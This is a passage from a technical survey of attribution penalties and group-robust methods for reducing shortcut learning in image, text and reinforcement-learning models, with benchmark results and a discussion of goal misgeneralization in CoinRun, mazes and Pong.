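### Penalizing the largest gradient nearby

Ghitu and colleagues return to penalizing attributions but extend the penalty to a neighborhood of each example. They call their method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons", and its loss is

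ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

The R4 penalty takes the maximum over input changes ξ of size less than ε. In the watermark example, the basic penalty measures the slope only at x = 1, where it is 0. With ε = 0.3, the R4 penalty also covers values down to 0.7, where the slope is 2. The loss needs no weight decay, so the network can remain sensitive to core features.

If the masked gradient is at most δ* everywhere in the neighborhood, the paper shows that changing the marked features can change the output by at most

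δ*ε(1 + ε/2)

The proof wrongly assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits the second derivatives. The function sin(100x)/100 is a counterexample, since its slope is at most 1 but its second derivative reaches 100. The result is still true, and a tighter bound holds, because a function whose slope never exceeds δ* along a path of length ε can change by at most δ*ε over that path.

This simpler argument weakens the paper's theoretical case against Heo and colleagues' method. Interval bounds limit the whole change in output within the neighborhood, including any higher-order changes, which Ghitu and colleagues argue are overlooked when interval bounds are combined with the basic penalty. The case for R4 therefore rests mainly on its experimental results.

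Finding the exact maximum is intractable even for fully connected networks, so R4 also has three versions:

- The sampled version computes the gradient at several random points in the neighborhood and keeps the largest value. It is easy to run on large networks but will usually miss the true maximum.
- The adversarial version searches for the worst point step by step. Each step takes two forward and two backward passes, and the result can still fall short of the maximum.
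- The certified version passes intervals forward through the network and then backward through the gradient calculation. The result is a range that contains every possible gradient in the neighborhood, so the penalty can't be too low.

The algorithms in the paper do not quite match the loss. The loss penalizes the size of the gradient in the neighborhood, but for images the algorithms measure how far that gradient departs from the gradient at the training example. A penalty on this change alone would be zero for a network that uses the shortcut linearly. If f(x) = 5x, for example, the gradient is 5 everywhere. Adding the basic penalty would fix this, because the size of the gradient at any nearby point can't exceed its size at the training example plus the largest change.

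### Results on images and text

The table gives worst-group accuracy for Ghitu and colleagues' experiments. Their Decoy MNIST uses the original small gray squares, which may be why the basic penalty did much better there than on half-image decoys. Decoy DERM adds colored squares to pictures of skin lesions.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 48.4% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
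| Basic penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 64.8% | 63.0% |
| Interval bounds + basic penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| R4, sampled | 88.9% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 78.2% |
| R4, adversarial | 89.5% | 70.5% | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| R4, certified | 94.7% | 78.1% | 82.3% | 71.5% |

The certified version did best on three of the four datasets. On Decoy MNIST, its error rate for the worst group was 5.3%, compared with 14.6% for the basic penalty. The evidence from real photographs is less clear. On ISIC, the certified version was only 0.6 points ahead of Heo and colleagues' combination, and its results had a standard deviation of 9.2 points. The sampled version did best on ISIC but had a standard deviation of 29 points on the plant images, so a single training run could turn out very badly.

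Ghitu and colleagues tried the basic penalty with a better attribution at the same point, SmoothGrad's averaged gradients. Worst-group accuracy was 85.3% on Decoy MNIST and 64.6% on ISIC, almost the same as with the ordinary gradient. R4 instead penalizes the largest gradient, which can be high even when the average is low.

They also ran the sampled and adversarial versions on two larger pretrained networks, the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model BERT. For ResNet-18, they used images from Salient ImageNet and a score that is higher when noise in spurious regions harms accuracy less than noise in core regions does. Ordinary training scored 48.5, the basic penalty 51.6, and R4's adversarial version 68.5. The basic penalty reduced average accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5%, but the adversarial version kept it at 99.1%.

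BERT was trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. Each test review contained one of the two words, chosen at random. A small numerical change to a word doesn't generally produce another word, so the researchers defined the neighborhood by substituting words. The sampled version replaced marked words with random entries from a list of known spurious words. The adversarial version went through the marked words one at a time and chose the replacement that produced the largest gradient.

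| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Basic penalty | 71.4% | 64.7% |
| R4, sampled | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| R4, adversarial | 86.8% | 83.0% |

With ordinary training, BERT relied almost entirely on the added word. The adversarial version removed most of this reliance, although its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points. Replacing one spurious word with another has an advantage over making small changes to pixels, because it is close to the shift the network faces at test time.

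### Missing and inaccurate masks

R4 can work when designers mark only some of the examples. Ghitu and colleagues report that annotating 20% of the training examples was enough to mitigate shortcut learning. On Decoy MNIST, the certified version's accuracy stayed about the same as they removed masks, and collapsed only when none were left. When they reduced both the data and the masks, this version lost less than 10% in accuracy on both Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM.

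These experiments also raised doubts about the older methods. At first, the researchers removed masks while leaving weight decay unchanged. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of the basic penalty and of Heo and colleagues' methods hardly depended on how many masks remained, but it fell quickly when weight decay moved away from its best value. This suggests that weight decay produced much of the benefit that earlier papers had credited to the masks. On Decoy DERM, however, accuracy fell slightly as masks were removed. The certified version used no weight decay on Decoy MNIST, so its success there is better evidence that the penalty itself works.

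To test inaccurate masks, the researchers enlarged them, shrank them, shifted them slightly or moved them far from the shortcut. Enlarging the masks reduced R4's accuracy the most, because the penalty then suppressed core features as well. Shifting and moving them also reduced accuracy, especially on Decoy DERM, where the masks are large. Shrinking them had little effect, which is surprising because the uncovered part of a gray square still reveals the digit. One possible reason is that full masks on other examples covered the same pixels.

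The basic penalty and interval-bound training also lost accuracy as masks got worse, but at almost the same rate for every type of error. Both did slightly better than certified R4 when masks were enlarged, but worse with the other errors. A stronger penalty therefore makes it more important not to mark core features by mistake. Ghitu and colleagues advise designers to prioritize the quality of masks over their number, and their results favor a slightly undersized mask when the edge of a shortcut is uncertain.

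### What the certificate guarantees

The certified version can provide a guarantee for a particular example. If its upper bound on the size of the masked gradient is δ*, then no change of total size ε or less in the marked features can alter the output by more than δ*ε. If the highest class score leads the next by more than twice that amount, the classification can't change. This guarantee covers every permitted change, not just those a search has tried.

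The guarantee weakens as the mask grows. If each of 16 marked pixels can change by 0.1, the total size of the change is √16 × 0.1 = 0.4. If half of a 28 × 28 image is marked, the total is almost 2. The gradient bound may also be too loose to be useful. On the plant images, the certified range of possible gradients was about 89 wide on average, compared with 0.93 on Decoy MNIST. With a range that wide, a small change in the background could have a large effect on the output.

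A guarantee for small changes also does not cover larger ones. In the watermark example, a network can have a perfect certificate for changes of up to 0.4 and still give opposite answers at 0 and 1. In CoinRun, a certificate for small changes in the color of the end wall would not show what the agent does when the wall is absent. Designers could choose a radius large enough to include that change, but the bounds would become looser, and the penalty might then prevent the network from learning the task.

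The certificate covers only marked features, so a network can satisfy it by relying on an unmarked shortcut or by ignoring nearly all of its input. On ISIC, the certified range of gradients for the marked patch was much narrower with the basic penalty (0.0017) than with certified R4 (0.90), but the basic penalty had lower worst-group accuracy. The range for core features under the basic penalty was only 0.002, which suggests that the network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as the patch.

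Interval bounds also scale poorly to large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues left the certified version out of their ResNet-18 and BERT experiments. Even on small networks, its accuracy dropped rapidly when they used a different number of layers from the one they had tuned it for. The certified range for the marked features stayed close to zero throughout, so the certificate did not reflect this drop.

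## What the benchmarks show about generalization

If an attribution penalty works as intended, a network that attributes less to spurious features should also be more accurate after a distribution shift. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption on chest X-rays and came to doubt it. Newer methods have produced larger gains in accuracy, but it is often unclear how much of the gain comes from the change in attributions.

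### Chest X-rays with a misleading site or view

Viviano and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two medical centers. In the training data, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one center and 90% of those without it came from the other. The validation and test data reversed this pattern. Earlier networks trained on such combined data had often relied on the patient's shoulder, so the researchers masked the edges of the images.

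The second task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The misleading feature was the view (whether the beam passed through the chest from front to back or back to front), which matched the diagnosis 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing. Experts had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia, and the mask covered everything outside the boxes.

A network that used only the site or the view would have a test AUC of 0.10, far below the 0.5 of random guessing. The researchers compared ordinary training with five ways of using the masks:

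- The basic penalty is the one by Ross and colleagues.
- GradMask penalizes the masked part of the gradient of |ŷ₁ − ŷ₀|, the difference between the two class scores. Unlike the basic penalty, it does not vanish when the network considers both classes equally likely.
- Activation matching shuffles the pixels under the mask and adds λ‖o(x_shuffled) − o(x)‖ to the loss, where o is the network's internal activation. It uses no attribution. Instead, it measures what happens when the marked region actually changes.
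- Adversarial matching trains a second network to tell from the activations whether an image was shuffled, and trains the main network to prevent this.
- Training on masked images uses only the shuffled copies, although the test images are normal.

To measure attribution quality, the researchers selected the pixels with the largest input gradients, as many as the expert region contained. They then divided the overlap between the two regions by the area of their union. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

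| Training | Site: AUC | Site: overlap | View: AUC | View: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Basic penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial matching | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

On the site task, GradMask and activation matching improved both AUC and overlap. Training on masked images gave the highest AUC but slightly less overlap than ordinary training. These gains are modest given the variation between runs, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.09.

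The view task shows the difference between overlap and AUC more clearly. Activation matching did not improve overlap, but it raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, close to the 0.76 that ordinary training reached when view and disease were unrelated. GradMask produced the best overlap, but its AUC was no better than guessing. The link between overlap and AUC was similarly weak when overlap was measured with integrated gradients or with a method that blanks out parts of the image.

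The link did hold on an artificial task, where the network had to distinguish images with one cross from images with two, and the label could also be predicted from which bottom corner contained a box. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0 when the box switched corners. The methods that moved attributions away from the box also improved AUC, although the two gradient penalties trained unstably and never reached the best performance. As in Decoy MNIST, the shortcut occupied its own region of the image, so a mask could separate it exactly from the core feature.

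Viviano and colleagues suggest why real X-rays are different. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so a filter learned from the lungs may also respond to similar textures elsewhere. This produces attributions outside the expert region even if the network is not using a shortcut there. A misleading feature may also be present inside the region. For example, the X-ray view changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the lungs, so a network's attributions could overlap perfectly with the expert region even if the network relies on the view.

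The overlap measure always highlights the same number of pixels, so it shows where the largest gradients are but not how large they are. A network could become much less sensitive to the masked area without any change in overlap. The researchers caution that they tested small medical datasets with large shifts, so their results do not rule out a stronger link elsewhere.

The search for settings chose λ = 0.0001 for the basic penalty on both tasks, the lowest value allowed, so the penalty was probably almost inactive. The drop from 0.70 to 0.57 on the site task may therefore have another cause, such as the different learning rate. However, the penalty didn't help in a second experiment with λ = 1 either, where the AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training.

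### Comparing a label map with a background map

A newer method does without masks. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train two classifiers together, one to predict the label and one to predict the spurious feature, such as the background. For each image, they compute a Grad-CAM map from each classifier and penalize the similarity of the two maps:

ℓ(label) + λ_c · ℓ(spurious feature) + λ_s · similarity(label map, spurious-feature map)

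The method treats the weights inside Grad-CAM as constants during the update, which avoids differentiating a gradient. Training still takes about twice as long because there are two networks. One weakness is that the penalty updates both networks, so the second classifier can also reduce the similarity by moving its own map to a different part of the background.

Medina and colleagues compared their method with Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed and which reweights groups. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and Spawrious, a set of AI-generated dog pictures to be classified by breed. In the hard version of Spawrious, each breed appears on two backgrounds in training and on different ones in testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, for five measures of similarity.

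| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 39.6% | 84.1% | 54.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.0% | 84.1% | 90.3% | 54.4% |
| eX2L, absolute difference | 87.5% | 82.6% | 88.1% | 66.3% |
| eX2L, cosine | 85.7% | 84.1% | 87.7% | 64.3% |
| eX2L, soft Dice | 86.9% | 83.3% | 81.8% | 54.1% |
| eX2L, structural similarity | 85.1% | 80.9% | 86.0% | 46.1% |
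| eX2L, Jensen–Shannon distance | 85.1% | 84.1% | 87.7% | 38.0% |

On Waterbirds, most of the gain over ordinary training probably comes from balanced sampling. Both eX2L and Group DRO drew training images equally from every group, while ordinary training drew them at random. When the researchers screened 11 similarity measures, training with the penalty reached only 16% to 53% worst-group accuracy on validation images with random sampling, compared with 80% to 86% with balanced sampling. They did not report ordinary training with balanced sampling, which would show how much the penalty adds. The closest substitute for that comparison is Group DRO, which did about as well as eX2L without using attributions.

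The result on hard Spawrious is better evidence for the penalty. Group DRO also used balanced sampling there but was no more accurate than ordinary training, so balance alone is unlikely to explain an 11-point gain. But the size of the gain is uncertain, because the best version's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.7 points over three runs. Three of the five versions did worse than ordinary training. With ConvNeXt, a larger network, ordinary training reached 34.4%, Group DRO 47.7% and eX2L 50.4%, so the penalty added only 2.8 points over Group DRO.

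The soft Dice and cosine similarity measures penalize cells that are bright in both maps, but the absolute-difference measure rewards any difference between the maps. With that measure, the label classifier can lower its loss by brightening a cell that neither classifier was using. The absolute-difference measure's success on hard Spawrious therefore doesn't show that a smaller overlap was responsible.

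On CelebA, eX2L at best equaled Group DRO. Medina and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between hair color and gender, which involve the same part of the picture. Separate maps cannot solve the problem of one region holding both core and spurious information.

They also compared the internal features of Waterbirds images with land and water backgrounds. The distance between the two sets of features was 144 after ordinary training, 128 after Group DRO and 20 after eX2L. eX2L removed most of the background signal that remained after Group DRO, but improved worst-group accuracy by at most 1.5 points. A network can evidently represent the background without basing many answers on it, as Fel and colleagues also found when they penalized the gradient alone.

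### Guiding networks with bounding boxes

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested a version of Waterbirds in which every training image of a waterbird had a water background and every training image of a landbird had a land background. Two of the four combinations of bird and background were therefore missing, so neither balanced sampling nor any other reweighting of the training images could reveal the shortcut.

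The researchers drew a box around the bird in only 1% of the training images. Their preferred loss rewards the network for the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box:

share = Σ MₚAₚ⁺ / Σ Aₚ⁺

Here Aₚ⁺ is the positive attribution at pixel p, and Mₚ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. Shrinking all of a network's attributions by the same factor reduces the basic penalty but does not change this share.

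The experiments used an ordinary ResNet-50; an X-DNN, for which integrated gradients take little compute; and a B-cos network, whose design provides an explanation of each output. The loss applied to attributions at either the input or the final layer. The table gives accuracy on the two groups that were missing from training.

| Network | Guidance | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
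| ResNet-50 | None | 39.6% | 53.7% |
| | Input | 42.4% | 47.9% |
| | Final layer | 56.1% | 60.7% |
| X-DNN | None | 39.8% | 38.6% |
| | Input | 47.0% | 49.2% |
| | Final layer | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| B-cos | None | 37.2% | 43.4% |
| | Input | 40.4% | 56.1% |
| | Final layer | 41.0% | 53.1% |

Rao and colleagues emphasize that guidance raised the B-cos model's accuracy on waterbirds on land, which they call the worst group, from 43.4% to 56.1%. But the model was less accurate on landbirds on water both before and after guidance, so its lowest accuracy on any group rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%. Guiding an ordinary ResNet-50 at its final layer produced the largest improvement in lowest group accuracy, from 39.6% to 56.1%. Guiding the same network at its input reduced its accuracy on waterbirds on land.

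These gains are useful, but the models still rely largely on the shortcut. Accuracy for birds on their usual backgrounds was still about 96% to 99%. Better attributions also did not predict the largest gains. On ordinary photographs, B-cos networks had the best-localized input attributions before and after guidance, but on Waterbirds this guidance raised their lowest group accuracy by only about 3 points.

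In another experiment, the researchers kept the same images and labels but made the background the intended target and rewarded attribution outside the box. With B-cos networks, accuracy on pictures of waterbirds on land rose from 56.6% to 62.8% on this task. The training labels fit both tasks equally well, so only the boxes indicated which one the researchers intended. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, use the same ambiguity to argue that designers should supply the object's general category, such as "bird".

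Liu and colleagues' method obtains an attribution map for this category from CLIP, a model trained on images and text. It trains one set of internal features to match the map and another to match its inverse, then uses only the first set for prediction. It needs no group labels or hand-drawn boxes. They report that its advantage over other methods is greatest when groups are missing from training or the spurious correlation is especially strong. Because the method also changes the network's architecture and discards features, its gains do not show that attribution matching alone would help.

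Rao and colleagues generally found a tradeoff between localization and accuracy when the training and test data were alike. The earlier linear example predicts this, since the background remains informative until the distribution shifts. But on one dataset of everyday photographs, using boxes on just 25 images increased the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 points, while the accuracy score fell by only 0.3 points.

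### Concept masks for vision transformers

In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) apply the idea to large pretrained networks and generate the masks automatically. A language model lists visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and a segmentation model finds them in the training images. The researchers then fine-tune a network on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes.

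The attribution method is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. It gives each image patch p a relevance Φₚ between 0 and 1. The loss includes −log Φₚ, averaged over patches that show a concept, and −log(1 − Φₚ), averaged over the rest. The first term rewards relevance on concepts and the second penalizes relevance elsewhere. A third term encourages the network to keep its own predictions, because attribution training alone severely reduced accuracy.

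The researchers tested the networks on several kinds of unfamiliar images. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, and ObjectNet varies the background, viewpoint and pose of objects. A synthetic test moves the object to different places in the image. The table shows how ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, performed when the researchers removed parts of the loss.

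| Training | Familiar images | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Moved objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% | 33.4% |
| Full loss | 82.6% | 24.1% | 42.3% | 38.6% |
| No penalty outside concepts | 82.5% | 19.1% | 41.7% | 34.9% |
| No reward on concepts | 81.3% | 24.1% | 42.1% | 38.6% |
| No prediction term | 79.8% | 18.0% | 39.7% | 37.3% |

The penalty accounts for more than half of the gain on ImageNet-A and most of the gain on moved objects. Rewarding relevance on concepts added nothing in either case. This is some of the best evidence that an attribution penalty can improve accuracy in a modern network. But ObjectNet, which deliberately varies backgrounds, improved nearly as much without the penalty, so other parts of the method also matter.

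The evidence that concept masks work better than object masks is weaker. In a separate comparison, ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 16.1% to 24.1% with object masks and to 26.1% with concept masks. But the paper also reports 24.1% and 27.8% for the same network with concept masks. Because these results vary by up to 3.7 points between experiments, a 2-point advantage is weak evidence that concept masks are better.

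Fine-tuning also improved the overlap between relevance maps and objects in all four networks that Elisha and colleagues tested. DeiT gained the most overlap (12.5 points) but the least accuracy on ImageNet-A (about 6.8 points), while ViT-B gained the least overlap (5.3 points) but the most accuracy (about 8.2 points). Four networks are too few to establish a pattern, but this agrees with the X-ray results. A method can improve both attributions and accuracy even when the size of one improvement is a poor predictor of the size of the other.

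Accuracy improved about as much on classes left out of fine-tuning as on the classes used in it. On ImageNet-A, the average gain was 8.0 points for the left-out classes and 7.3 points for the others. The networks had therefore learned more than where to look for particular objects. The same study adapted older methods to this setting. On images with rotated objects, ViT-B's accuracy rose from 40.3% to 42.2% with GradMask, 44.8% with the basic penalty, 51.7% with object masks and 52.2% with concept masks.

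### Methods that use group labels instead

Designers who can label the spurious feature in each training image may not need attributions at all. Group DRO looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss on whichever group has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g]

If waterbirds on land have the highest loss, training concentrates on them, and a network that relies on the background cannot satisfy the objective. The method acts on errors, so it doesn't matter whether the spurious feature has a location or whether an attribution measures it correctly. But it requires some training examples in which the shortcut fails.

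Last-layer retraining needs fewer labels. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced a version called deep feature reweighting. Designers train a network in the ordinary way, freeze everything except its final layer, and fit a new final layer to held-out examples with equal numbers from every group. This works if the network has already learned the core features but gives too much weight to the spurious ones.

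Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why such retraining sometimes helps even without balanced groups. Retraining performed much better than ordinary training when groups were better balanced in the held-out data than in the training data, but no better when the group proportions were the same. The experiments did not support the researchers' initial hypothesis that held-out examples produce a different kind of decision boundary. Methods that appear to need no group labels succeeded mostly because they indirectly gave rare groups more weight, for example by emphasizing examples that the first network got wrong.

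The accuracy of these methods also depends on the features they start from. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) lists published worst-group accuracies for Group DRO of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. In its own experiments, applying Group DRO only to the final layer of a simply trained network gave 65.4% and 75.7%. The published values are higher than the best results Medina and colleagues obtained with eX2L, 87.5% and 84.1%, but the comparison isn't exact because they changed the group proportions. They also left out last-layer retraining, and call for a benchmark that gives both kinds of method the same number of annotations.

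High worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network has stopped using the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that last-layer retraining could improve worst-group accuracy on medical images but left the network susceptible to spurious correlations. The improvement may also be specific to the groups in the benchmark. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the kinds of examples within the rare group, such as the bird species, and the worst-group accuracy of one leading method fell by about 34.7%.

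Attribution methods have the clearest advantage when a group is missing from the training data, as in Rao and colleagues' experiment and the original CoinRun levels. Group DRO then has no examples of that group to upweight, and last-layer retraining has to get them from elsewhere. A box around the bird still provides information missing from the labels, because it marks the part of the image the network should rely on.

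### Settings chosen with data from after the shift

Nearly all these methods require choosing how strong the correction should be and when to stop training. Researchers often make both choices using validation data in which the shortcut fails. A developer who faces an unknown shift has no such data, so published results can overstate what that developer would achieve.

An appendix by Viviano and colleagues shows how much the choice of validation data can matter. In their main experiments, the validation data had the same reversed correlation as the test data, and activation matching had a test AUC of 0.68 on the view task. When they used validation data that resembled the training data instead, its AUC was 0.83 on the validation data but only 0.33 on the test data, slightly below the 0.37 for ordinary training. No method exceeded 0.43 on the test data.

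The learning rate was the same as before, and the penalty's strength had only changed from 1.6 to 1, so the choice of when to stop training probably explains much of the drop. In another experiment, the researchers included extremely weak penalties in the search. A strength of about 10⁻¹² was selected for activation matching, and the AUC was still 0.71. They suggest that even tiny values have a strong effect on this task because the unmasked regions are small. But the learning rate was also almost 600 times lower than for ordinary training, and combined with a well-chosen stopping point, it may have contributed more to the AUC than the penalty did.

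Results on the site task were more encouraging. With validation data like the training data and the penalty strength λ fixed at 1, GradMask reached a test AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training. Training on masked images, which has no penalty strength to choose, reached 0.78. However, the learning rates still came from the earlier search on shifted data.

Other studies differ in how much they depend on such data. Rao and colleagues removed two groups from the usual Waterbirds validation set because those groups were missing from training and revealed what the test data look like. Their gains are smaller than many published ones but closer to what a developer could expect. Medina and colleagues chose when to stop training by the mean of average and worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. Elisha and colleagues used two of the shifted test sets themselves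 to compare standards for accepting a concept. On ImageNet-A, their chosen standard did about 3 points better than the alternatives, a larger difference than the apparent benefit of concepts over object masks.

Group-based methods have the same issue. The study with the changed bird species used worst-group validation accuracy to choose settings and decide when to stop training, as earlier work had. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) separates methods that use group labels only in validation data from methods that use none, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) marks in its results which labels each method needed. Without such distinctions, a method can appear to need no knowledge of the shortcut even though that knowledge was used to choose its settings.

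Viviano and colleagues recommend taking validation data from a different environment, such as another hospital. Designers don't have to know exactly what differs there, as long as the shortcut is less reliable than in training. This is practical, but it changes the comparison between methods, because designers who can also label the groups in the new data could use it to retrain the final layer instead of just choosing the strength of a penalty.

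## From spurious features to wrong goals

Training an agent not to use a marked feature could still leave it with a wrong goal, because the agent may have several other ways to earn the same reward, some of which use no spurious feature. A bird classifier has fewer alternatives, since without the background it can use little except the bird.

### A penalty on the wall in CoinRun

In the original CoinRun levels, the coin always lies beside the end wall. Suppose that designers notice this, mark the wall's pixels and train the agent to minimize

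−J(π) + λ · E Σₚ Mₚ (∂ log π(a | x)/∂xₚ)²

Here J(π) is the average reward of policy π, x is the screen image, and a is the agent's action. The mask Mₚ is 1 for wall pixels and 0 for all others. At least three policies earn about the same reward in training.

| Policy | What it uses | Penalty | Behavior when the coin moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek the coin | Obstacles and coin | 0 | Collects the coin |
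| Keep moving right | Obstacles | 0 | Runs past the coin |
| Head for the end wall | Obstacles and wall | Above 0 | Runs past the coin |

The penalty rules out only the policy that heads for the wall. The training reward can't distinguish seeking the coin from always running right, since even an agent that seeks the coin has to run right until the coin comes into view. An agent can therefore satisfy the penalty and still learn to always run right, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

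Enlarging the mask to cover every pixel except those of the coin and the obstacles would not help, because the penalty for an agent that keeps moving right would still be zero. Penalizing all pixels equally would be worse, because it would favor this agent over one that seeks the coin and so has to be sensitive to it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a *CoinRun* policy that ignored the pixels and chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. With coins in random places, it collected the coin in 55.5% of levels, compared with 59.1% for an agent with ordinary training. The blind policy's input gradient is zero everywhere, so a gradient penalty could not affect it, whatever the mask. The trained agent avoided obstacles better, but it still ran past the coin. In one level, it kept jumping against the right wall with the coin in view behind it.

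Designers could instead reward attribution on the coin. This would force the agent's output to depend on the coin but would not specify how. An agent that jumps slightly more often when a coin is in view would meet the requirement even if it never turned back to collect one.

The penalty may change little even for the critic, whose proxy goal does involve the wall. A critic that values the wall and one that values the coin can give the same estimates on every training level. They would then guide the actor in the same way, so correcting the critic might not change what the actor learns.

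### Masks in the mazes

In the maze with cheese, the proxy was the upper right corner. A mask over that corner would cover the cheese too, because the cheese was always there in training. An agent that goes up and right whenever the maze allows would escape the penalty, like the agent that keeps moving right in CoinRun.

In the maze with the yellow gem, color and shape belong to the same pixels. Let sₚ be 1 where the object covers pixel p and 0 elsewhere, and let cₖ be the strength of color channel k. The image of the object is then xₚₖ = sₚcₖ. A spatial mask penalizes every derivative ∂f/∂xₚₖ inside the object, which discourages the use of both shape and color. To discourage only the use of color, designers would have to penalize the effect of changing the whole object's color at once:

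∂f/∂cₖ = Σₚ sₚ · ∂f/∂xₚₖ

Positive and negative derivatives can cancel in this sum, so an agent could still respond to the object's outline. But designers would need to locate the object in every frame and decide in advance that color is the spurious feature. The training reward doesn't determine which feature is spurious, since the goal was always both yellow and a line. Like other gradient penalties, this one covers only small changes, whereas the test made a large one by replacing yellow with red.

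These cases suggest that a penalty could work only if the proxy goal depends on a variable that designers can identify, either in the input or inside the network, and can penalize without also penalizing the core feature. There must also be no other proxy that earns the same reward without that variable, or at least none that training finds more easily than the intended goal.

### Attribution and concepts in reinforcement learning

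Pong comes closer to meeting these conditions, because the two paddles and the ball occupy separate parts of the screen. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so their vertical positions correlate at 0.996. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents learned to use the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Attribution maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked sensible, but when the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agents did no better than random play.

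Delfosse and colleagues discovered the problem with a concept-bottleneck agent, which makes its decisions in readable steps. It starts from a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. Fixed functions compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them, and a decision tree uses these relations to choose an action. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

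Removing a variable has the same effect as an infinitely strong penalty on it, so this is evidence that cutting reliance on a separable variable can correct an agent's behavior. It is weaker evidence about goals, because goal misgeneralization requires an agent to skillfully pursue the wrong goal, and an agent that plays at random once the opponent disappears has lost its capability. The experiments also included a version of the game that is closer to a test of goals. There, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, so an agent could skillfully line up with the wrong object.

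Changing the reward also worked in Pong. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, the agent learned to play without relying on the opponent. In CoinRun, removing objects from the list would have the same weakness as a mask, since an agent can keep moving right without knowing where the wall is. The researchers note that their method does not yet extract the kinds of concepts needed for mazes and platform games.

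Other researchers have used attributions to train agents, but mostly to cope with distracting backgrounds or to make agents easier to interpret. The method of Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, is the nearest to an attribution penalty. Their agent estimates Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a when the screen shows s. The method keeps only the pixels with the highest attributions, blanks out the rest, and adds the following term to the critic's loss:

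λ · E[(Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²]

The mask M is 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 for the others. The agent also learns to predict this mask from an altered version of the image. The method outperformed earlier methods on a benchmark that changes the colors and backgrounds of simulated control tasks.

But M comes from the agent's own attributions, not from designers, and Bertoin and colleagues assume that these attributions are reasonably good from the start. If a CoinRun critic already relied on the end wall, the method could strengthen that reliance.

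*Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022) trains a new policy whose gradient maps match more informative maps computed from an existing policy. A second term in the loss keeps the new policy's behavior the same as the existing one's, so if the existing policy has a wrong goal, the new one should learn it too.

*AutoFocus-IL* (2025) comes closer to the basic penalty. It trains an agent to imitate an expert and adds a penalty on internal activations outside the regions that a vision-language model considers important:

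imitation loss + λ‖(1 − g) ⊙ ψ²‖

Here g is the map of important regions and ψ is the network's internal activation at each location. The penalty limits activation in unimportant regions but does not directly limit how much those regions affect the network's actions.

*GazeAct* (2026) guides a robot's attention with recordings of where people looked while operating it. Weak guidance (λ = 0.001) improved on the baseline in every task, but strong guidance (λ = 10) did worse than no guidance. *ViSaRL* (2024) uses a few human-drawn maps to teach an agent's image encoder which parts of an image matter, without penalizing the policy.

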